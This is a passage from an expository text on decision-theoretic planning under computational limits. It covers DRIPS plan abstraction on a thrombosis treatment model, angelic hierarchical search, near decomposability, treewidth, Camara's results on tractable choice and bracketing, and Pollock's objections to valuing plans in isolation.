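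A strategy could include up to four tests, seven-day waits between them and a rule for whom to treat. For example, one strategy was to perform plethysmography, wait a week and perform venography (an X-ray with injected dye) if the first result was negative, and treat if either test showed a thigh clot. The model contained 6,206 strategies, while the published study that supplied its data had compared only 24.

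Haddawy, Doan and Goodwin (1995), in *Efficient Decision-Theoretic Planning*, report that DRIPS found the best strategy after evaluating 655 abstract and concrete plans. A separate decision-tree program confirmed the answer. In *Focusing Attention In Anytime Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1996), Haddawy writes that DRIPS eliminated 5,551 strategies, or 89%, without explicitly examining them. The true number is slightly higher, because some of the 655 plans evaluated were abstract.

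DRIPS also evaluated only 13 of 258 plans for diabetic patients with a suspected foot infection. In a model of beer brewing, it examined 4% to 25% of the plans, depending on the type of beer.

Haddawy, Doan and Kahn also ran DRIPS without combining deaths and money into one utility function. The program then eliminated a strategy only if another was better on both counts. Under this stricter test, DRIPS eliminated 83% of the strategies instead of 89%, leaving five. The cheapest was to test and treat nobody, which cost an average of $1,905 per patient and led to 15.9 deaths per 1,000 patients. The safest began with ultrasound, added venography if the ultrasound was negative, and treated any clot found. It cost $3,276 per patient and led to 4.5 deaths per 1,000.

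Two of the three strategies that the original study recommended were not among the five. The researchers traced part of the disagreement to an error in that study's model, in which half of all calf clots in effect went directly to the lungs. The model was meant to have such clots spread to the thigh first.

### Running times

Evaluating an abstract plan takes longer than evaluating a concrete one, so a method that evaluates fewer plans isn't necessarily faster. Haddawy and his co-authors therefore compared the running times of DRIPS and branch-and-bound, a standard method that searches a decision tree and abandons a branch once it can't beat the best plan found so far. They varied the cost assigned to a death from $50,000 to $500,000. DRIPS was faster at every value, and in the most extreme case it took 15% of the time branch-and-bound took.

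They also varied the maximum number of tests. The total times below follow from the published times per strategy.

| Strategies in the model | DRIPS, seconds per strategy | Branch-and-bound, seconds per strategy | DRIPS, total | Branch-and-bound, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 51 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 37,310 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 2.2 hours | 20.3 hours |

In these tests, DRIPS used as little as 4.4% of the memory that branch-and-bound needed, because it stored only a few plans at a time.

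DRIPS scaled much worse than in the theoretical best case, where the number of evaluations grows only logarithmically with the number of strategies. Between the two models, the number of strategies rose 236-fold and DRIPS's total time rose about 155-fold, almost in proportion. Longer plans in the larger model, which take more time to evaluate, may explain part of the difference from the best case. DRIPS still scaled much better than branch-and-bound, whose time rose about 540-fold. Haddawy, Doan and Kahn call the comparison inconclusive and say that DRIPS can perform better where good abstractions are available.

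### Choosing what to refine next

DRIPS has to choose which abstract plan to refine and which action to refine within it. The best plan to refine is the one with the highest upper bound. No other plan's lower bound can be higher than that upper bound, so no other plan can eliminate this plan, and the search has to refine it eventually. Goodwin showed in 1995 that this is the best rule for an agent that wants the optimal plan.

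The second choice is harder. Haddawy, Doan and Goodwin compared three rules:

- The default rule refines the first abstract action in the plan.
- The priority rule follows a ranking supplied by the user, who gives high priority to actions whose members differ greatly.
- The sensitivity rule estimates how far refining each action could lower the plan's upper bound, and divides this by the number of new plans the agent would have to evaluate.

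In the clot example, refining the abstract test could change the cost of the test by up to $180 and the expected cost of unnecessary treatment by up to 0.08 × $5,000 = $400. The total is $580, or $290 for each of the two new plans. If refining an action with ten members could change the expected cost by $1,000, that would be only $100 per new plan, so the sensitivity rule would refine the test first.

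The choice of rule made little difference in a small version of the thrombosis model, where all three rules came close to the best case of 10 to 16 evaluations. In the version with 6,206 strategies, both the priority rule and the sensitivity rule did much better than the default. With the sensitivity rule, the number of plans evaluated stayed about the same whatever the cost of a death, since the rule adapts to the utility function. When that cost was high, the priority rule required slightly more evaluations but less time, because applying it takes almost no calculation.

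The team also tried a filter based on stochastic dominance. One plan dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of utility. The agent can then discard the other plan without computing either expected utility. In the thrombosis model, the filter reduced 6,206 strategies to 232 before DRIPS started.

### Stopping before the search is complete

An agent may have to act before DRIPS has eliminated every plan but the best. DRIPS can stop at any time and return the plans that remain. Haddawy describes two ways to choose among them. An optimistic agent takes a plan from the class with the highest upper bound, and a conservative agent takes one from the class with the highest lower bound.

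The agent can also calculate the most it could lose by stopping:

largest possible loss = highest upper bound of any remaining class − lower bound of the chosen class

If the agent in the treatment example stops before opening any family, it should choose from the first, whose interval is [60, 75]. Any treatment in that family is at most 75 − 60 = 15 worse than the best. If another family had the interval [40, 80], the two ways of choosing would disagree. The optimistic agent would pick from that family and could lose up to 40, while the conservative agent would stay with the first and could lose up to 20. The conservative choice always has the smallest maximum loss, because the highest upper bound is the same whichever class the agent picks, and the conservative agent picks the class with the highest lower bound.

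This formula gives what the agent might lose by stopping, but whether further thought is worthwhile also depends on what the agent gives up by spending time on it.

Haddawy argues that an agent that may be interrupted should consider the most important features of a problem first. An abstract plan covers the whole sequence of actions from the start but leaves some details open. If the hierarchy puts the features with the largest effect on utility at the top, the agent can reject disastrous courses of action early and leave small differences in cost for later. An agent that instead limits how many steps ahead it looks may miss a disaster just beyond the limit.

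An agent that acts while it is still planning needs to choose only its first action right away. It may still have to refine later actions, because otherwise the intervals may be too wide to separate the possible first actions. After a test, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities in its remaining plans.

### Angelic descriptions of high-level actions

DRIPS's interval has to include the utility of every member of a class, even members the agent would never choose. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe instead described each high-level action by the best way to carry it out. They call these descriptions "angelic" because they assume that whoever fills in the details will choose in the agent's favor, which is reasonable when the agent fills them in itself. Their method applies to problems in which actions have certain effects and known costs, so the plan with the highest utility is the one that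 reaches the goal at the lowest total cost.

Suppose an agent can get to the airport by train for $12 or by taxi for $40. A cost range that covers every way to get there must span at least $12 to $40. An angelic description needs to bound only the cheapest way, so it could give a range of $10 to $15. The upper bound means that at least one way costs no more than $15, even if the agent doesn't yet know which.

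This can justify eliminating options earlier. In the treatment example, suppose the agent knew that some treatment in the first family was worth at least 72. It could then eliminate the third family, whose treatments are worth at most 70, before opening the first. With DRIPS's lower bound of 60, it had to open the first family before eliminating the third. Even with the bound of 72, the agent would have to open the first family to find out which treatment to give.

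An angelic description also uses two sets to bound the states the agent can reach. The larger set contains every state that some way of carrying out the action might reach, and possibly others. If it contains no goal state, the agent can discard the plan. The smaller set contains only states that the agent can certainly reach by choosing the right details. If it contains a goal state, the agent can commit to the abstract plan before filling in those details.

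*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018) restates a guarantee that Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proved in 2008 for angelic hierarchical A*. This search repeatedly extends or refines the abstract plan with the lowest lower bound on cost. It finds the best refinement of the top-level action after a finite number of steps if the lower bound on every action's cost is greater than zero. Without this condition, the search could keep adding free actions forever. If every action costs at least $1 and the agent has a plan that costs $20, it can ignore all plans with more than 20 actions.

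The guarantee, called hierarchical optimality, is that no refinement of the top-level action is better than the plan returned. Primitive optimality is the stronger guarantee that no better plan exists at all. The difference matters when the hierarchy leaves out some sequences of actions. If "go to the airport" includes only the train and the taxi, the search will never find the bus, even if it is cheaper. The same limit applies to DRIPS, whose thrombosis network contained no strategy with further tests after the decision to treat.

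### When nearly every class has to be opened

Wide intervals can make the search slower than evaluating every option. Suppose the 12 treatments are the same as before, but the agent has looser bounds of [50, 85], [25, 76] and [40, 80] for their families. It can't eliminate any family at the start. It opens the first and finds, as before, that the best treatment there is worth 74, but the other two families could contain something better, so it has to open them as well. It makes 15 evaluations instead of 12 and uses 3 × 16 + 12 × 8 = 144 look-ups instead of 96.

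For three-step plans, a search that eliminates nothing until the end evaluates 1 + 3 + 12 + 36 + 144 + 432 + 1,728 = 2,356 plans. This takes 23,872 look-ups, 73% more than the flat calculation.

Intervals are wide when members of a class differ greatly, but they can also be wide when members are similar, because the bounds may combine the best features of different members, as with the two tests for a clot. Uncertainty also builds up over several steps. If each of three abstract actions succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, all three succeed with a probability between 0.51 and 0.73. With ten actions, the range is 0.11 to 0.35, so the upper bound is more than three times the lower one. Doan and Haddawy could not show in general how much wider their computed ranges are than the true ones.

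Two plans may also share a source of uncertainty. Suppose drug A is always worth 5 more than drug B with the same follow-up care, but the choice of care can change the utility by 20. The intervals might be [55, 75] for A and [50, 70] for B. They overlap, so DRIPS can't eliminate B, even though every plan with B is worse than the same plan with A. An agent that compared the two drugs for each type of care could eliminate B immediately.

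A good hierarchy groups actions that have similar effects on the things that matter most to utility. Haddawy, Doan and Goodwin laid out the thrombosis network quickly, but writing the abstract action descriptions was laborious. Haddawy proposed automating more of this work. A program would weight each feature of the world by its effect on utility, then work backwards through the actions to weight the features that affect utility indirectly. It would then repeatedly group the most similar actions, much as TUBA groups states.

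Like TUBA's classes, a hierarchy built this way depends on the utility function. Haddawy reports that a hierarchy in the DRIPS experiments remained effective when the utilities changed but the features kept their relative importance. After a larger change, the agent may have to regroup its actions before it can eliminate many of them by class.

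## Loosely coupled models and separable utilities

An agent can also save computation by dividing its problem into parts and solving each separately. A hospital manager, for example, can usually choose a new boiler without thinking about which antibiotics the doctors prescribe. The division gives the right choice if the parts don't influence one another and the agent's utility is a sum with one term for each part. Parts of the real world usually influence one another, but often only weakly or through a few variables. A model whose parts interact this way is loosely coupled.

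### Near decomposability

Herbert Simon and Albert Ando's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961) calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak, but not negligible, between them. Simon later used the example of a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat spreads quickly through a room and slowly from one room to another.

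Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. Every minute, each cubicle's temperature moves 20% of the way towards the temperature of the other cubicle in its room, and 1% of the way towards the other room's average. The first room's cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the second room's at 20 and 10.

| Minutes | Difference between cubicles in the same room | Difference between the rooms' averages |
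|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 8.2 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 1.3 |

Over a short period, the agent can forecast each room while ignoring the other. After three minutes, the error in any cubicle's temperature is at most 0.35 degrees. After 100 minutes the error is over 4 degrees, but by then the agent only needs to track each room's average temperature, because every cubicle is within 0.03 degrees of that average from about the tenth minute. Simon and Ando proved that linear systems behave this way if the connections between their parts are weak enough.

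An agent can therefore plan each part separately if the consequences of its choice arrive soon, and can replace each part with a summary if the consequences arrive late. Ten parts with ten yes-or-no variables each have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, but an agent that considers the parts one at a time has only 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 states to consider.

Near decomposability describes how the world changes, and utility may not separate into the same parts. If the agent wants both rooms to be equally warm, it can't evaluate one room alone, even if the wall between them lets no heat through.

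### Variable elimination and treewidth

Variable elimination takes advantage of loose coupling in a Bayesian network by summing out one variable at a time. Suppose a flu outbreak makes it more likely that a hospital is short of nurses and that a patient is infected. The shortage and the infection each make a complication more likely.

| Variable | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Outbreak | 0.2 |
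| Shortage | 0.5 in an outbreak, 0.1 otherwise |
| Infection | 0.4 in an outbreak, 0.1 otherwise |
| Complication | 0.5 with both shortage and infection, 0.2 with infection only, 0.1 with shortage only, 0 with neither |

The agent finds the probability of a complication in three steps:

1. It eliminates the outbreak by adding up the cases with and without one. Shortage and infection occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.048. In the same way, the probability is 0.132 for shortage only, 0.112 for infection only and 0.708 for neither.
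2. It eliminates the shortage. An infected patient with a complication has probability 0.048 × 0.5 + 0.112 × 0.2 = 0.0464, and an uninfected one has 0.132 × 0.1 = 0.0132.
3. It eliminates the infection by adding these two numbers, which gives 0.0596.

If a complication has utility −1,000, doing nothing has an expected utility of −59.6. Hiring temporary nurses subtracts 10 from utility, but it rules out a shortage and lowers the probability of a complication to 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. The expected utility is then −42, so the hospital should hire them.

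To eliminate a variable, the agent must consider it with every remaining variable that shares a table with it. The outbreak shares tables with two other variables, so step 1 covers 2³ = 8 combinations. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of such neighbours any variable has when it is eliminated, counting links created by earlier steps. A network's treewidth is the smallest width of any order. For *n* yes-or-no variables and treewidth *w*, elimination in the best order takes roughly *n* · 2^(*w*+1) operations.

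The example has a treewidth of 2, and a simple chain has 1. With 30 variables and a treewidth of 3, the agent has to consider about 30 × 2⁴ = 480 combinations instead of 2³⁰. A square grid's treewidth equals its side length, so a 10-by-10 grid requires about 205,000 combinations and a 30-by-30 grid about 1.9 trillion.

The order in which variables are eliminated greatly affects the size of the tables. If one disease causes 20 symptoms, eliminating the disease first produces a table over all 20 symptoms, with over a million entries. Eliminating the symptoms first never involves more than two variables at once. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but simple rules, such as always eliminating the variable with the fewest neighbours, often work well.

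An agent can also design its model to keep the treewidth low. Wentworth and Lorell expect realistic agents to use latent variables, which the agent doesn't observe directly but that account for the connections between things it does. Bark, leaves, wood and roots tend to occur together, and "being a tree" explains why. A table of 20 correlated yes-or-no traits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. If the traits are independent once the agent knows whether the thing is a tree, 41 numbers are enough and the treewidth is 1.

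Treewidth depends on which variables are connected and not on how strongly, so a weak connection adds as much computation as a strong one. An agent can drop weak connections, but this introduces an error. If the agent in the example treats the shortage as independent of the outbreak and uses the shortage's overall probability of 0.18, it calculates a 0.0558 probability of a complication instead of 0.0596, but it would still hire the nurses.

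### Computing only the difference between options

Someone who orders lunch doesn't expect the order to affect most of what they care about. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a full calculation of expected utility would have to include Dad's collection of old milk bottles, but the choice between a lamb karahi and a sisig burrito doesn't depend on the bottles. They propose that an agent compute only the difference in expected utility between the options and look up parts of its model only as it needs them. They call this lazy utility maximization.

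The saving is exact under two conditions. Let *x* stand for the variables that the choice affects and *y* for the rest, and suppose that utility is a sum f(x) + g(y), with no term that mixes the two. For options *a* and *b*,

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ [p(x|a) − p(x|b)] · f(x) + Σ [p(y|a) − p(y|b)] · g(y)

The choice doesn't affect *y*, so p(y|a) = p(y|b) and the second sum is zero, even if *x* and *y* are correlated. If the choice affects 4 of 30 yes-or-no variables, the agent needs 2⁴ = 16 utility look-ups per option instead of 2³⁰.

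The agent still has to find the probabilities of those 16 combinations, which may depend on variables the action doesn't affect. In the hospital example, hiring nurses doesn't affect the outbreak or the infection, but the agent has to account for both to work out the probability of a complication. The cancellation therefore reduces the number of utility look-ups, while the computation needed to find the probabilities depends on the treewidth of the relevant part of the network.

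A mixed term makes the comparison depend again on variables that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the karahi is worth 6 on a free afternoon but only 1 before a meeting, because it makes the diner sleepy, while the burrito is worth 4 either way. Lunch doesn't affect whether there is a meeting, but the diner still has to consider the probability of a meeting, *q*. The karahi's expected advantage is 6(1 − *q*) + *q* − 4 = 2 − 5*q*, so the diner should order it only if *q* is below 0.4. A term like this adds one variable to the calculation, but a term that combines all 30 variables may require the agent to consider 2³⁰ combinations again.

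Some mixed utilities still allow a shortcut. If utility is a product f(x) · g(y), *g* is always positive, and *x* and *y* are independent under each option, the agent can rank its options by *f* alone, because *g* only multiplies the difference by a positive number. This doesn't always work if *x* and *y* are correlated.

The cancellation also fails if the agent treats its choice as evidence about earlier events. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) discusses a case, credited to Robert Stalnaker, in which smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a gene both makes people want to smoke and raises their risk of cancer. Suppose the gene has a probability of 0.3 overall, 0.6 among smokers and 0.1 among non-smokers. Cancer has a probability of 0.2 with the gene and 0.01 without it. Smoking has a utility of 1, and cancer has a utility of −100.

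| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Choice counts as evidence about the gene | 1 − 12.4 = −11.4 | −2.9 |
| Gene keeps its earlier probability | 1 − 6.7 = −5.7 | −6.7 |

On the first calculation, p(y|a) and p(y|b) differ for a variable that the choice can't influence, so the agent has to evaluate the gene and the cancer. On the second, both cancel and only the pleasure of smoking is left. Pollock defends the second calculation. He leaves the probabilities of states before the action unchanged and works out the action's effects only forwards in time. He also proves that the agent need only distinguish earlier states by the features that change the probability of an outcome, which in this case is just the gene. An agent that uses Jeffrey's conditional probabilities gets the full saving in computation only if its choice carries no information about things it can't affect.

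Real choices often affect many variables slightly. Wentworth and Lorell expect the differences to shrink quickly as they spread through a model, and a simple bound shows when they do. Suppose the choice directly affects one yes-or-no variable, each variable directly influences at most two others, and switching one parent changes a child's probability by at most 0.3. Each step away from the choice then multiplies the total change by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If every variable adds between 0 and 1 to utility, an agent that stops after ten steps misjudges the difference in expected utility between its options by less than 0.01, and it looks at no more than 2,047 variables, however large the model is. But if each variable influences four others, the limit per step rises to 1.2, and small effects may add up to large ones far from the choice.

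Wentworth and Lorell leave open the general algorithm for computing such differences.

### Stored instrumental values

An agent can avoid tracing the consequences of every choice to the end if it remembers how useful intermediate things are. Money, for instance, has instrumental value, because people want it mainly for what it can buy. An agent that has stored a value for money can compare two prices without planning how to spend the money it saves.

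Wentworth and Lorell relate this to dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman popularized. The stored values should satisfy the Bellman equation, which means each state's value must equal the value the agent calculates by working back one step from the states that may follow it.

Stored values can become inconsistent because the agent usually computes them from other stored values and doesn't update them all at once. Suppose a concert ticket is worth 50 and a voucher's only use is to get that ticket free, so the agent has stored 50 for both. When it learns that the concert has been cancelled without refunds, it lowers the ticket's value to 0 but leaves the voucher at 50. It would then give up something worth 30 for a worthless voucher. Until the agent corrects the voucher's value, no single set of probabilities and utilities explains its choices about tickets and vouchers.

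The agent can detect this error locally by comparing the voucher's stored value, 50, with the value of the best thing it can get for the voucher, 0. But correcting one value may mean that others need correcting too, so a single piece of news can require a lot of recalculation. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could account for some of the ways people depart from ideal Bayesian behaviour, and that beliefs can become inconsistent in the same way.

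A local check can also miss an error. Suppose two tokens can only be exchanged for each other, and the agent has stored a value of 100 for each. The values are consistent, although both tokens are worthless. With a discount factor of 0.9, the check would detect the error, because each token would have to be worth 0.9 times as much as the other, which is possible only if both are worth 0.

### Choosing from many menus at once

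Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies which utility functions let an agent maximize expected utility in polynomial time when it has many decisions to make. The agent faces *n* lists of lotteries and picks one lottery from each, with every combination of picks allowed. Thirty lists of two lotteries have only 60 entries in total, but they give the agent 2³⁰ combinations to choose from.

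An agent that brackets narrowly chooses from each list as if the others did not exist, which takes only 60 evaluations. This finds the best combination if utility is additively separable:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the result of the lottery from list *i*.

Narrow bracketing can fail for other utility functions. Camara gives the example of someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so utility is the largest of the amounts received. For each of two fruits, the person can bet on heads or tails in the same coin toss, and a winning bet yields one piece of that fruit. Betting on heads for one fruit and tails for the other guarantees a utility of 1. Someone who considers each fruit separately is indifferent between heads and tails and may bet on heads for both, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

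Camara proves that, for symmetric utility functions, no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than narrow bracketing. A utility function is symmetric if swapping two results leaves it unchanged, as for an investor who doesn't care which asset an amount of income came from. If such a function isn't additively separable, maximizing its expected value is NP-hard.

The proof turns logical formulas into menus of lotteries. Take four clauses: (A or B), (not-A or B), (A or not-B) and (not-A or not-B). The agent chooses one lottery from each of two menus, and the payments depend on the roll of a four-sided die with one face for each clause. The first menu offers a lottery that pays 1 on the faces whose clauses contain A and another that pays 1 on the faces whose clauses contain not-A. The second menu offers the same choice for B. If utility is the largest payment, a combination's expected utility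 is the share of clauses that the corresponding truth assignment makes true. Here every combination yields 3/4. With hundreds of variables and clauses, choosing the best combination means making as many clauses true as possible, which is NP-hard. Camara then shows how to adjust the payments for every other symmetric utility function that isn't additively separable.

If an investor's utility depends only on total income, it is additively separable only if it rises linearly with income, which makes the investor indifferent to risk. So if P and NP differ, an investor who dislikes risk can't maximize expected utility in polynomial time on every set of menus.

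Additive separability is enough only because the agent may combine the lotteries freely. In the knapsack problem, the value of a load is also the sum of the values of its items, but the weight limit makes each choice depend on the others, which makes the problem NP-hard. To make each choice separately, an agent needs both a separable utility function and a separable set of options. The theorem limits how well one algorithm can do across all menus as they grow. It doesn't rule out a good choice from any particular menu, because an algorithm could have that answer stored in memory.

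### Limited interaction between decisions

Many preferences are neither symmetric nor additively separable. Where someone lives affects how much they value sunscreen, snow boots and gasoline, but once the city is fixed, the value of each product depends little on the others. With three cities and 20 products, each with two options, there are 3 × 2²⁰ = 3,145,728 plans. The agent can instead choose the best option for each product in each city, which takes 3 × 20 × 2 = 120 evaluations, and then compare the three totals.

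Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. The agent works through its decisions in order and finds the best choice in each one for every combination of a few decisions it hasn't yet settled. The method resembles variable elimination, except that the agent takes the best value at each step instead of adding up all values.

To measure how much decisions interact, Camara draws a graph with a point for each decision. Two decisions are separable if, for any fixed results of the others, utility is the sum of a term that depends on one and a term that depends on the other. A line joins every pair that isn't separable. Deleting points and lines, and merging points joined by a line, can turn this graph into one where every point is joined to every other. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of points that such a graph can have. Utility is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than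 the logarithm of the number of decisions.

In the city example, lines run only from the city to each product. Camara gives the Hadwiger number as 1, but by the paper's definition it is 2, because two connected points already form such a group. Either way, the number doesn't grow as the agent adds products. For a symmetric utility function, either every pair of points is connected or none is, so Hadwiger separability reduces to additive separability.

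Camara's general theorem is that expected-utility maximization is intractable unless utility is Hadwiger separable. The theorem assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, that no algorithm solves 3SAT in less than exponential time, even with a polynomial amount of advice prepared for each problem size.

Camara also claims the converse, that Hadwiger separability is enough for tractability when the agent can combine its choices freely. This conflicts with a known hardness result. Suppose the decisions form a square grid and utility is the sum of xᵢ · xⱼ over neighbouring pairs. The grid is planar, so its Hadwiger number is at most 4, whatever its size. But lotteries can be designed to reward any combination of choices by any pair of neighbours, and finding the best choices on a grid with such arbitrary rewards is NP-hard. Low treewidth is a safer condition because it rules out large grids,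 whose treewidth grows with their side length.

Camara made the paper's main claims in a talk in November 2024, and in April 2026 Camara's homepage still listed the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

### Three properties that conflict

If an agent can't maximize its true objective in polynomial time, it might settle for a guaranteed share of the best possible value. Camara proves that, for many objectives, no choice rule has all of these properties:

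- It is tractable.
- It guarantees some fixed share, however small, of the best possible value.
- It satisfies the expected-utility axioms, so that its choices maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function.

This result assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3SAT, even with a polynomial amount of advice. Any two of the three properties can hold together without the third.

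A larger version of the fruit example shows how the conflict arises. There are 100 fruits and a die with 100 equally likely faces. For each fruit, the agent can choose a lottery that pays 1 on face one, or a lottery that pays 0.99 on that fruit's own face. An agent that judges each fruit by its average amount always picks the first lottery, because its average is 0.01 and the other's is 0.0099. All its lotteries then pay only on face one, so the expected value of the largest payment is 0.01. The best combination covers every face and is worth about 0.99. With more fruits and faces, the narrow bracketer's share of the best value approaches zero.

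A greedy agent takes the fruits in order and picks the lottery that adds most to those it already has. After the first fruit, another payment on face one adds nothing, so the agent switches to the other lotteries and finds the best combination. Camara shows that tractable methods can guarantee at least half of the best value for such objectives. But these methods don't exactly maximize the expected value of any continuous utility function. An observer who tests for the axioms would therefore call the agent irrational, even though it does much better by its own objective.

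One objection is that hardness results describe only the worst case. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara replies with the example of an algorithm that takes one minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and accept a worse option if it hasn't finished. Camara agrees that this is perfectly reasonable but points out that the usual definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. As a point about the axioms, this is fair. But for an agent that cares more about making good choices than about always making the best one, the greedy method and the one-minute rule are both acceptable, and the conflict matters little.

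### Bracketing in people's preferences

People do bracket their choices. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) tested this with investment decisions, divisions of money between people and a shopping task. Depending on the experiment, 40–43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0–16% made choices consistent with considering all the decisions together. With an adjustment for how precisely each model predicts behaviour, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants. The results fit Camara's prediction but don't establish why people bracket. Camara's theorems concern how the work of choosing grows with the number of decisions, and people may also bracket small problems that they could easily solve in full.

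*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2024) describes bracketing with a model called hierarchical expected utility. The model covers lotteries whose results have several dimensions, such as a car's safety, comfort and cost. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer combines the dimensions of each possible result into one utility, then averages over the results. Another agent might average each dimension first, then combine the averages. A third might consider each possible safety rating in turn and evaluate the remaining uncertainty about comfort given that rating.

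These procedures can give different answers. Suppose a policy will give one of two people an income of 1 and the other nothing, with equal probability, and a policymaker values incomes by the sum of their square roots. Combining first makes the policy worth √1 + √0 = 1, whichever person receives the income. Averaging first gives each person an expected income of 0.5, which makes the policy worth √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. The second value is higher because it reflects only the inequality in the two people's prospects, while the first reflects the inequality that is certain to result.

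In Ke and Zhang's model, a hierarchy is a collection of sets of dimensions that includes the set of all dimensions, and any two sets are either nested or disjoint. The agent evaluates the risk within each set and passes the result up to the set that contains it. The agent may also evaluate one set separately for each result in another, as with comfort and safety. Ke and Zhang show how to infer the hierarchy from an agent's choices.

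If a hierarchy groups 30 yes-or-no dimensions into ten brackets of three, the agent considers 10 × 8 = 80 combinations instead of 2³⁰. But it may not make the same choice as an expected-utility maximizer. In one application, the agent finds a certainty equivalent for each source of income, meaning the sure amount it considers as good as the risky one, and adds these up. Suppose it uses square-root utility, and one source pays 100 if a coin lands heads while another pays 100 if the same coin lands tails, with each paying nothing otherwise. Each has a certainty equivalent of (0.5 × √100)² = 25, so the agent values the pair at 50. It would therefore choose two sure payments of 30, which total 60, over the risky pair, which always pays 100 in total. Ke and Zhang work out when narrow bracketing leads to dominated choices of this kind.

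Camara keeps all the expected-utility axioms and derives bracketing from limits on computation. Ke and Zhang instead derive it from conditions on preferences, without considering computation, and allow agents to violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Ke and Zhang's model describes how people may simplify risky choices, while additive separability is a condition under which an agent can simplify without changing its choice.

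### Pollock's objection to valuing plans in isolation

Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that an agent can't choose actions or plans by comparing their separate expected values. In one example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Suppose each delivery is worth 100, each trip costs 10, and loading both metals at once adds an expected 40 in damage to the springs. Moving both together then has an expected value of 150, and moving either alone has an expected value of 90. An agent that compares these three actions will overload the truck, although making two trips has an expected value of 180.

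Comparing plans instead of actions creates another difficulty, because plans can differ in scope. Suppose an office robot needs to deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivery is worth 10 to the first and 8 to the second. Delivering to the first office is better than delivering to the second, but worse than delivering to the second and then recharging the robot's battery, which is worth 8 + 5 = 13. Delivering to the first office and recharging is better still, at 15. Pollock concludes that a plan of limited scope will usually not be optimal, since one can almost always improve a rival plan by adding an unrelated goal. Plans for the agent's whole future would avoid this problem, but with only 300 yes-or-no properties they would have to cover 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations.

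He proposes that the agent should keep a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It values a new plan P by how much P adds to the master plan M:

MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M)

MEV stands for marginal expected value. More generally, the agent should make any change to the master plan that raises its expected value, including changes that drop some plans and add others.

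This formula is a difference in expected utility, so a plan has a value of its own under the same conditions that allow cancellation. If utility is additively separable and P affects different variables from the plans in M, then MEV(P, M) is the same whatever M contains. The robot can compare the two offices without considering the battery, because recharging adds 5 to both sides. For such plans, separability fully answers Pollock's objection. Pollock himself relies on something close to separability. He assumes that the values of plans ordinarily sum when the plans are merged, that the agent can find the exceptions with a feasible amount of reasoning, and that it can often repair them without starting again.

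Separability even solves a problem that Pollock uses to show how hard planning can be. An agent earns $100 for each of 300 blocks it removes from a table. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. Pressing a block's button costs $2 and removes the block for certain if it is ordinary, but only with probability 0.1 if it is greasy. The agent can press up to 300 times, and between presses it can pay $1 to see which blocks remain. A flat model has 2⁶⁰⁰ states, and Pollock reports that none of the decision-theoretic planners he surveyed could solve the problem. But people immediately see that they should press each button once and never look.

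The rewards add up and each press affects only one block, so the agent can evaluate one block on its own. The first press is worth 100 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) − 2 = $53 on average. A block that survives must be greasy, so another press is worth at most 100 × 0.1 − 2 = $8. No press is worth more than $53, and pressing every button once earns that amount 300 times, so no plan can do better.

Even with a separable utility function, an agent can't choose plans independently if they compete for the same resource. Two errands may each have a fixed value, but if both use the battery, adopting one can make the other fail. If the battery is the only connection between errands, the agent can still calculate the best choice for each level of remaining charge. With 30 possible errands, fixed values and a battery that holds ten units of charge, it can fill in a table of 30 × 11 = 330 entries instead of checking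 2³⁰ sets of errands. Each additional shared resource multiplies the size of the table, so this method works only when errands share few resources.

When many plans interact, the agent can use Pollock's rule to recognise an improvement but not to find one. Suppose the agent with the truck has already adopted the plan to carry both metals together. Adding a separate trip for the gold would only cost another 10. To gain 30, the agent has to drop the joint trip and add both separate trips, which changes three plans at once. If it has 30 plans to add or drop, there are 4,525 possible changes involving at most three plans, and more than a billion of any size.

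## Planning in larger steps

Even after a problem is divided into separate errands, a single errand may take hundreds of actions. An agent can plan a long sequence with much less search if it first picks a few intermediate goals, then works out how to get from each one to the next. For example, someone driving from Lyon to Hamburg decides which cities to pass through before thinking about lanes and junctions.

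Suppose an agent has three choices at each of 12 steps, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 sequences. If it knows which states a good plan passes through after steps 4 and 8, it can solve three stretches of four steps separately. It then has only 3 × 3⁴ = 243 sequences to check, because the numbers for the stretches add up instead of multiplying. Finding the two states also takes work, but even if the agent searched all three stretches for every wrong pair, it could try about 2,000 pairs before it had done as much work as a direct search.

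This compares the agent with one that lists action sequences. Dynamic programming also avoids listing them, but it needs a table of states, so intermediate goals are most useful when there are too many states for a table.

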